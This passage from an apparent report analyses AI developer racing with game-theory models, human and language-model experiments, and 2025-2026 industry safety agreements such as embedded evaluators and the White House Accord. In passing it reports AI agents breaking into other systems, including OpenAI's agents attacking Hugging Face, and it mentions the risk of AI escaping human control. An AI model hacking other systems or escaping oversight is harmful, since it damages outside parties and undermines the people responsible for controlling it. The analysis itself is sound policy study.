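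At the other extreme, if self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, then a second process adds no danger.

| | B starts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − *z*, 1 − *z* | 1 − *z*, −*z* |
| **A does not** | −*z*, 1 − *z* | 0, 0 |

If *z* is below 1, both players start and both prefer this to neither starting, so there is no dilemma for them, although the public may suffer. If *z* is 3/2, there are two equilibria, as in the earlier table for a shared catastrophe. Either neither player starts and each gets 0, or both start and each gets −1/2. If both have started, a player that stopped alone would get −3/2.

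Conitzer compares the second equilibrium to two tenants who light candles in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each thinks the other's candles could burn the house down anyway. He finds it strange that sensible people would get into this situation, and suggests habit could explain it. The tenants started with tiny candles, which were safe enough, and kept lighting candles when only large ones were available. AI companies may likewise expect one another to press ahead because they always have.

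Conitzer thinks the real situation is probably somewhere between the two extremes. The risks from separate engineering mistakes should add up, but the risks from a flaw in the methods that every company uses may not. A developer that stops always removes some danger if the risks add up, but otherwise developers face the weakest-link problem again.

### Is racing in anyone's interest?

People who favour racing usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma between countries. They argue that whoever builds AGI first may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate everyone else, so coming second is too dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accepts much of this argument but rejects the conclusion that countries should race. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma and revises it twice. The table gives the payoffs to country A.

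| | Neither races | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After allowing for greater risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They make the first change because a race increases several risks at once. AI might escape human control, its owners might misuse it, or a country that was losing might attack before its rival finished. AI-guided intelligence could reveal the positions of nuclear submarines, which would weaken deterrence. Technical work to make AI obey its owners would not prevent a war or stop the owners from misusing it.

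The second change reflects doubt about how much the winner gains. A country might need a lead of many generations of AI to dominate its rivals, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got that far. This argument is weaker for companies, which can win a large market share with a much smaller lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking this is correct, but racing still has a slight advantage in the last row. If B doesn't race, A gets 3 either way, and if B does race, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so A never does worse by racing. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size, but the order alone produces this result.

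Their argument would be stronger still if the table included the possibility that a catastrophe is worse than defeat. If the outcome where both race were worth −1 to A, A would do better to hold back even against a racing rival.

A's choice also influences B's. Suppose B is 90% likely to race if A does. With the payoffs in the last row, A can expect 1.2 from racing. If A's restraint lowers B's chance of racing to 50%, A can expect 1.5 from holding back. A breaks even if that chance falls to 60%. In the original prisoner's dilemma, it would have to fall to about 27%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what A should do if B is certain to race whatever A does, a situation they consider unrealistic.

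They also argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between companies and countries. That claim is harder to defend for companies. Conitzer quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

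*The Tragedy of Productivity* defends the opposite view, that racing is always the better strategy and that AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons were. It cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons. But each side in a war wants to harm the other, and using drones didn't risk a catastrophe for both. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its definition of a "structural tragedy" already includes the point in dispute, that defection is the better strategy.

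Abraham and colleagues take a middle position. In their model, two countries choose between a normal programme and an accelerated one that does less to reduce risks. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk, the countries are likely to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the countries will build AGI, so in their model restraint can make AGI safer but cannot prevent it.

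### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Whether developers pace or race depends largely on whether they can respond to one another. Suppose each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model had to choose one speed permanently, at a hazard of 8%. A firm that raced against a pacing rival would get 12.5, compared with 10 if both paced. The rival would get 4.3, compared with 7.7 if it raced too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms would race. In the model itself, pacing is possible at this hazard only because each firm expects that if it speeds up, the other will too.

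In Gan's model, developers choose a fixed share of computing power and never revise it, which is one reason a voluntary limit fails. Real companies watch one another and change their plans, so the model is probably too pessimistic. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, which see each other's progress either immediately or after a known delay. With six companies, some of them secretive, it would be harder to tell who had stopped cooperating.

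The size of the loss matters too. A company's owners can lose only what the company is worth to them, whereas the governments that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss also have reason to care about their citizens' deaths. A government may therefore prefer restraint at a level of risk its own companies would accept.

The hardest assumption to check is that waiting makes AI safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises by itself. In Gan's, knowledge builds up month by month, and without that buildup even the common rule would not slow the developers down. Supporters of racing argue that researchers can't learn to control advanced systems until they have some to study. If the threshold in the example rises at 0.3 instead of 0.5 when the firms hold back, the hazard at which pacing becomes worthwhile goes up from 5% to 7%.

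Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safety research may need advanced systems, but point out that researchers also need time with each one. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping. And faster AI development does little to speed up passing laws or negotiating treaties.

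## How do people and AI models behave in experiments on these problems?

The arguments so far mostly assume that developers do whatever serves them best. People in experiments often don't. Researchers can't easily experiment on real AI companies, but several teams have asked ordinary people or language models to play the part of one.

### Two people in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment that paired people online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

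A player who won the race after making Unsafe moves risked losing the prize and all earlier earnings. The probability of this loss was the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk.

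Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted they would choose it less often at 90%. In the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later, people chose it 64% of the time. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

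Even with the 90% maximum risk, both players have a reason to choose Unsafe now and then, because the prize goes to whoever is slightly ahead. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe. A single Unsafe move then wins the race and carries a risk of only 10%, so it raises the player's expected payoff from 59 units to about 99. Two players who always choose Unsafe can expect only about 7 units each, compared with 59 for two who always choose Safe.

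The clearest pattern was that people tended to copy their opponent's previous move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had just done so. Someone with a 45% chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent chose Safe would have about a 65% chance after the opponent chose Unsafe. In an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

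The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely significant, and only with an adjustment for the player's first move. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their planned tests found nothing, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

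If people do match their rivals' unsafe moves, this could help or harm safety. A developer that expects its rivals to match a breach has a reason not to commit one, as in the repeated game. But once one developer has committed a breach, matching spreads unsafe development.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, seven language models played the two-player race against copies of themselves. The table gives the share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds.

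| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its moves followed a different pattern. The researchers trained a program to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. When predicting people's moves, the program relied mainly on the opponent's last move, which had 48% of the weight, compared with only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

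People also played in more varied ways than GPT-5-nano. The researchers sorted all the games into 11 typical patterns of play. People's games fell into all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into just three.

Changing the models' instructions to describe the company's executive as the most risk-seeking instead of the most cautious raised the share of Unsafe moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

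It is also unclear how well models understand the game. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and an expected payoff only 17%. Larger models may well do better, but a sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model understood the situation.

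Two of the models, both small ones from OpenAI, also played 180 races among three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16% of moves with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew, although one might expect that if every new developer is another rival for the prize.

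But adding companies also changed the payoffs. When two companies both chose Safe, each earned 1 per round, but when five all chose Safe, each lost 0.2. We therefore can't tell from these races how the number of companies alone affects behavior. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%), while GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position.

In these races, the danger falls on the player who takes the risk, whereas in an asymmetric externality it falls on others. We can therefore learn from the experiments about the pressure to keep up with rivals, but not about whether people will hold back to protect others.

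### Canals and bystanders in the laboratory

Experiments on irrigation come closer to one-way harm. *Head-enders as Stationary Bandits in Asymmetric Commons* (Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas, 2011) compared games played at Arizona State University with games in villages in Thailand and Colombia. Players first decided how much to contribute to a shared water system, and larger contributions produced more water. They then took water in turn, starting with the player furthest upstream.

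Players at the head end took more than an equal share, but if they took far too much, the players downstream rebelled. Groups therefore did well only when the players at the head end limited what they took. As with the dams in Nepal, the bargain worked because the players upstream needed something from those downstream, in this case their payments.

Reuben and Riedl (2013) also studied groups in which all players can contribute to a public good but some gain more from it than others, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*. Without punishment, every type of group drifted towards free riding. When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions rose. The players used this punishment to enforce ideas about what each person ought to contribute rather than to equalize earnings.

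Punishment of this kind gives victims a way to make the other side worse off, which they lack in the model of one-way harm. It would help the small medical software company only if the company could hurt a large AI developer without losing too much itself, perhaps through a court or a newspaper.

In the experiment reported in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players set up an institution that would penalise members who failed to contribute. The institution bound only those who joined. In theory, some players could form one while the rest benefited without contributing, as when four of the ten developers formed the stable coalition in the earlier example.

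The players often formed institutions, which increased cooperation. But they were unwilling to form one if someone else would free ride, even where theory predicted they would form it.

This makes a minimum-participation clause more believable than the earlier calculation suggested. Nine developers would lose money by refusing to proceed without the tenth, but people seem willing to lose money rather than be taken advantage of. That willingness could produce a larger coalition or none at all.

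The experiment that comes closest to testing harm that falls wholly on outsiders concerns ordinary products. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market in which firms could sell either a cheap product that cost a bystander money or a more expensive one that reduced this harm. The harm cost the firm and its customer nothing.

A purely selfish firm would sell the harmful product unless customers paid extra for the alternative. In Switzerland, many customers did pay extra, and many firms sold them the alternative. Stronger competition between sellers did not end this. Harmful products were more common when the experiment was run in China, although participants there cared about others as much as Swiss participants did outside the market.

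So some people will pay to protect strangers, which the models of one-way harm leave out. But the customers in this market knew how the products differed. A company that buys access to a language model usually can't tell how much its developer spent on preventing break-ins during testing.

### Language models in dilemmas

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models, mostly from 2025, on 1,535 stories about AI risks. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

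Each story is structured as a simple two-player game between copies of the same model. Overall, the models reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. The table shows the three games most relevant to safety coalitions. In the stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, as in the earlier table for a shared catastrophe. In Chicken, each player wants to press on while the other gives way, but both suffer most if neither gives way.

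| Game | Similar case among developers | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Mutual harm | 47% |
| Stag hunt | Shared catastrophe | 57% |
| Chicken | Two developers in a standoff | 77% |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated less often in the stag hunt, at 70%, although cooperating there requires no sacrifice if the other player does too.

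When the researchers removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish option about 91% of the time. Their cooperation in the full stories therefore seems to come largely from what the stories are about. A company that told its agent only to maximise a number might see much less cooperation.

Cobben and colleagues then tried five remedies on six of the models. A trusted mediator who recommended an action to each player raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62%. Contracts raised it by only 3 points. The effects of messages, side payments and penalties were between those two.

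Two of the remedies made Chicken more dangerous. Clashes in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts, because models often pressed on when they expected the other side to give way.

The researchers only described these remedies in the prompt. No model made or received a real payment, so the results show how models respond to a described contract or mediator. The best joint outcome is based only on the two players' payoffs, so an agreement that benefited two developers but harmed the public could count as a success.

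The test also leaves out one-way harm. Cobben and colleagues used only symmetric games, in which both players face the same choice, because they wanted to study cooperation separately from differences in power.

### Contracts between unequal partners

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) includes a board game with unequal power. Two language models, Red and Blue, cross a small board of coloured squares. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour, and each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour and two green ones. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for every chip it has left, but gets nothing if it doesn't reach the goal.

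On 40 of the 80 boards, Red could reach the goal alone, but Blue needed at least one of Red's chips. Suppose Blue needs exactly one chip and each player can finish in six moves. Without a deal, Red gets 70 points and Blue gets none. If Red gives Blue the chip, Red gets 65 and Blue gets 75. Red and Blue are in much the same position as developers A and B under one-way harm.

Blue could easily make the deal worthwhile by offering two of its own chips in return, but Wyse and colleagues found that the six models they tested did badly on the unequal boards. In one version of the game, a player could promise to spend chips on its partner's later moves and then break the promise, so whoever helped first took a risk.

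The researchers then let the players negotiate binding contracts before the first move. Some contracts covered particular squares and were written in either computer code or plain language. Others were side payments, in which a player promised up to 20 of its points if it reached the goal. In the example, a payment of 20 from Blue would leave Red with 85 and Blue with 55, so both would be better off than without a deal.

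In an experimental game, contracts could produce better results than ordinary trading. This supports the argument that the victim of one-way harm can pay the other side to hold back if both trust the contract. But a computer enforced the side payments at the end of the game, whereas promises about training runs are hard to check.

### A shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that falls partly on whoever causes it. Four copies of a language model each managed the electricity supply of one member of an energy community. They could store energy, reduce their use, add to a shared reserve or draw from it. Like a fish stock, the reserve refilled fastest when it was at a moderate level. The researchers told each copy to keep its own electricity running, and the copies could not communicate.

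In the experiment, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand, but overdrew it when demand was 10% or 20% too high. When demand was 20% too high, their early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum the reserve could replace in a round. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest, which left the models with less electricity later.

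The models could have kept the reserve going without caring about one another. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four selfish but patient users would have done so, but the models behaved more like users who cared little about the future.

This result counts against the argument that patient developers can sustain restraint without a contract, at least if they leave the decisions to agents like these. The models failed even though they bore part of the harm, as fishers do. But they couldn't talk to one another or see how much each had taken, so they couldn't agree on a limit or single out whoever broke it.

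### A developer, a regulator and a user

One experiment with language models placed the harm on someone other than the developer. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), three copies of GPT-4o or Mistral Large played a developer, a regulator and a user. The developer received a payoff of 4 if the user adopted its product, and making the product safe reduced its payoff by 0.5. A safe product was worth 4 to the user, while an unsafe one was worth 0.8 in one version and −0.4 in another. A strict regulator fined an unsafe developer 1.5.

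When the user adopted the product and the regulator was strict, the developer got 3.5 from a safe product and 2.5 from an unsafe one. With a lenient regulator, the developer got 4 from an unsafe product. Apart from the regulator, the user's only protection was to refuse the product.

In some games, users could find out whether the regulator was strict before they decided whether to adopt the product. When GPT-4o played the roles in one-round games, this made users more trusting and developers safer. With Mistral Large it had the opposite effect, and the usual result was an unsafe product that nobody adopted. In ten-round games with GPT-4o, developers and regulators cooperated at first, then less and less.

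The two models' results differed so much that the experiment is a poor guide to which regulations would work. It also had only one developer, so no coalition could form, and a victim like Medicare can't protect itself by refusing to adopt a product.

### From players to firms

The people in the race experiment were 28 years old on average and competed for £2. AI companies have investors, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and they compete with the same rivals for years. They may feel less free than individuals to give up profit for strangers, or they may be more afraid of bad publicity. The 56% rate of unsafe development in the experiment is therefore not a reliable estimate for companies. Comparisons between treatments are more useful, such as the finding that contributions rose when players could punish one another, but these also need to be checked in companies.

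Language models are an even less reliable substitute for executives, because one sentence in the prompt can reverse their behaviour. Their behaviour is better evidence about AI agents themselves. Some models cooperate almost always and others almost never, which matters directly if two companies let their agents negotiate or share computing power.

No published experiment appears to have tested AI developers who can agree to hold back and whose unsafe choices harm only other people. The race experiment would need only a small change to make a setback take money from a bystander instead of the winner. Two players who always chose Unsafe would then get 68 each, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe, whatever the risk of a setback. Any Safe moves would suggest how much the players were willing to give up for the bystander. The researchers could next let the players talk, sign a contract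 or accept a payment from the bystander, and measure how much each reduced the number of Unsafe moves.

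## What have AI developers agreed to, and has it held?

AI companies have made a few safety agreements with one another and several safety promises individually. These commitments test the theory more directly than a game played for £2, but they are few, and the companies publish little about how the commitments work.

### Sharing information and testing each other's models

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which leading developers work together on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum supports independent safety research through a fund, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement among its members to share safety information.

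Sharing is voluntary, and a member that withholds information breaks no rule. Felstead found very few public details of how the arrangement works, so outsiders can't tell how much anyone shares.

The agreement probably places little burden on members, because warning a rival about a weakness takes some staff time but doesn't delay a product. Suppose each of the six members puts effort worth 0.1 into a warning that is worth 0.3 to each of the others. Each member then gives up 0.1 and receives 1.5. A member that only listened would save the 0.1, but the others could stop sending it warnings. Restraint is harder to trade than information, because a developer that keeps a dangerous model private protects everyone, including rivals that do nothing in return.

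OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar trade in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Each company got a second opinion on its models from experts. Neither needed a penalty to make the other take part, because each could have withheld its own results.

The tests covered only publicly available models. Testing unreleased models would have been more useful, because the developer could still have delayed their release, but it would also have revealed more to a competitor. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models because they feared competition regulators.

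### Promises to pause

Developers give up much more by pausing than by sharing test results. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks this was because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

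In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. But the charter doesn't define which projects qualify, so OpenAI could decide that a rival wasn't safety-conscious enough. The promise also applies only when OpenAI is likely to lose the race, which is when it would give up the least by stopping.

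Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

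The company doubts that a pause by one company would do much good. In a June essay on AI systems that design their own successors, which Felstead discusses, it argued that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating a wider process for deciding what to do. If the least careful companies caught up during the pause, everyone might be less safe.

This is much the same as what happened in Gan's model when one developer slowed down alone. But the argument was just as true when Anthropic made the original pledge. The new policy removes the promise to pause when the company is under pressure from its rivals, which is when such a promise matters most.

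Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes a similar criticism of a related Anthropic provision, which allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. He likes the idea of a public rule that responds to what other developers do, but objects that this one only relaxes Anthropic's commitments and does nothing to limit the damage if something goes wrong.

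Anthropic also said in the June essay that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. The pause would have to include well-resourced companies in several countries, all stopping under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

This offer is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do. A company that preferred joint restraint to a race would make it, as the firms in the model of a shared catastrophe would at many levels of risk. But a company that didn't want to slow down could safely make it too, because nobody can yet verify such a pause. The dropped pledge is stronger evidence, though from only one company, that even a developer that talks a great deal about safety finds it hard to hold back alone.

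### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow the pace of development. As a first step, he pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then promised the same, with what he called "employee-like access". The two companies didn't sign a contract, and Anthropic's pledge didn't depend on anyone else making the same pledge.

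Evaluators may find something embarrassing or leak something valuable. They also take up the time of researchers who could be building products. But admitting them need not delay a model's release unless the company chooses to act on what they find.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. Anthropic was also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

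A month later, OpenAI named its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The details come mainly from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's own summary.

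| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff | Agreed questions, models and periods only |
| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as colleagues | Mainly employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the company may hold back | Customer data, legal advice and usually the design of its models | Anything too hard to provide, too sensitive for security or protected as intellectual property |
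| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can remove details in a few agreed categories | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, though not merely because it is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

OpenAI's other arrangements are narrower still in some ways. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, which check whether its models behave as intended. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

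Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator the same terms as METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, thinks OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. She told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's answer that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is glad that the programme exists,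 since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but he agrees that it doesn't provide employee-level access.

Some weeks before the announcement, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues fired may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

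The pledges had some effect. OpenAI admitted evaluators within about two months, and critics could quickly compare its terms with Altman's words because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe its own limits. But OpenAI risked only its reputation by offering less than it had promised. Before the programme began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or companies ignore their findings. It is too early to know whether OpenAI will ignore them.

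### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page document commits each company to four things:

- internal controls on its models, including controls to stop them hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems are fixed
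- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting without signing. No court can enforce the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

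These duties are more specific than most corporate safety statements, and the first responds to the break-ins of that summer. But the companies don't have to delay anything or stay below any level of capability, so the accord gives them little reason to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

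Each company can choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common auditor or method of testing. Suppose delays would cost a company 2 units with a strict auditor and 0.5 with a lenient one. Both auditors satisfy the accord, so the company will choose the lenient one unless customers or regulators can tell the difference and their response makes the strict one worth at least 1.5 units more to the company.

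By early December, the accord had produced little that outsiders could check. On 3 December, two months after the signing, officials met the signatories and set dates for starting some of the promised work. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company had until the end of the month to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it would introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each was to have minimum standards in place and would "aim" to have its board committee meet. Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in evaluators, and both linked this to the accord.

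### Which kinds of step companies agree to

The theory predicts that developers will readily agree to steps that benefit themselves and require little sacrifice, but rarely to restraint that benefits others and requires significant sacrifice. The table sorts the agreements and promises by how much sacrifice they require and whom they benefit.

| Agreement or promise | Main cost to the company | Who benefits | Result by early December 2026 |
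|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's information sharing | Staff time | Members | In place, with few public details |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests | Staff time and possible embarrassment | Both companies and their users | Completed |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause alone | Lost ground to rivals | Rivals and the public | Dropped |
| Anthropic's offer to pause with others | A delay, if others accept | Everyone in danger, including developers | No joint pause |
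| Embedded evaluators | Loss of secrecy and possible bad publicity | Mostly the public | Largely met by Anthropic, partly by OpenAI |
| White House Accord | Controls and audits | The public and the companies' shared reputation | Early stages |

The pattern fits the prediction fairly well. The two arrangements that required the least sacrifice from developers worked without any penalty for breaking them, and the only unconditional promise of restraint that required a significant sacrifice did not last.

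The embedded evaluators fit least well. Anthropic took on a real burden before it knew that anyone would match it, and much of the benefit goes to outsiders. Perhaps its leaders care about more than profit, like the Swiss firms that sold the harmless product. It may also have hoped to win back trust after its models' break-ins, or to head off stricter laws. All of these would reduce the net burden.

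But this is a weak test of the theory. Anyone who thinks companies avoid large costs would predict the same pattern, without knowing anything about stable coalitions. The model also makes a more specific prediction, that a small group could sustain real restraint while the rest stayed outside. No such group appears to exist. This doesn't contradict the model, which doesn't predict whether developers will make an agreement at all, but it leaves this part of the theory without a supporting example among AI developers.

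Nvidia signed the accord but earns most of its money from chips, so audits of its own models cost it relatively little. Its sales also depend on other companies continuing to build AI. Its position resembles that of a country that joins a climate treaty because the treaty requires almost nothing of it. None of the forum's members or the accord's signatories is Chinese, although Anthropic's proposed pause would need companies in several countries to take part.

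### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Developers may avoid costly agreements partly because the law discourages them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court doesn't consider whether the agreement did any good.

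Agreements to limit output usually fall into the second category. If two bakeries agree to bake less bread so that the price rises, they can't defend themselves by showing they needed the money for better ovens. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors not to develop or sell certain products, so a court might treat it the same way.

Sharing safety test results carries less legal risk because it need not reduce anyone's output. Each company can use the results and go on competing. The risk grows if the companies also exchange prices or release dates, which would help them coordinate in other ways.

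A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead describes a case in which an association of American engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to bad and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results, and the judges wouldn't accept the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

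However, the Supreme Court has declined to apply the per se rule where it had little experience of the type of arrangement, or where rivals must cooperate for the product to exist, as sports teams do. Felstead adds that most of the people in danger from AI have no part in any transaction with its developers. A judge might therefore be more lenient towards a pause triggered by a failed safety test, especially if someone independent supervised it.

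Even a modest risk of losing in court could deter companies, because a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses. In the earlier model of ten developers, each gained 6.5 if all held back. Suppose the pause cost each developer's customers 12 and there was a 20% chance a court would find it illegal. Each developer could expect to pay 0.2 × 36, or 7.2, so none would sign. If damages were limited to actual losses, the expected payment would be 2.4 and all would gain by signing.

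Federal officials can't remove the whole of this risk by promising not to prosecute, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too.

The law also works against the features that make an agreement stable. The earlier sections suggest that a pause is more likely to last if developers commit firmly, watch one another and penalise anyone who breaks the rules. Felstead points out that the same features would prove in court that an agreement exists.

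It is hard to tell how much the law holds companies back, because a company that didn't want to pause would have good reason to use the law as an excuse. But Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what developers may do together, which suggests that its concern about the law is genuine.

### A scheme for coordinated pausing

The most detailed proposal for a joint pause is by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023). In Felstead's summary, it has five steps.

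1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it further, stops developing and deploying similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
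5. Developers resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

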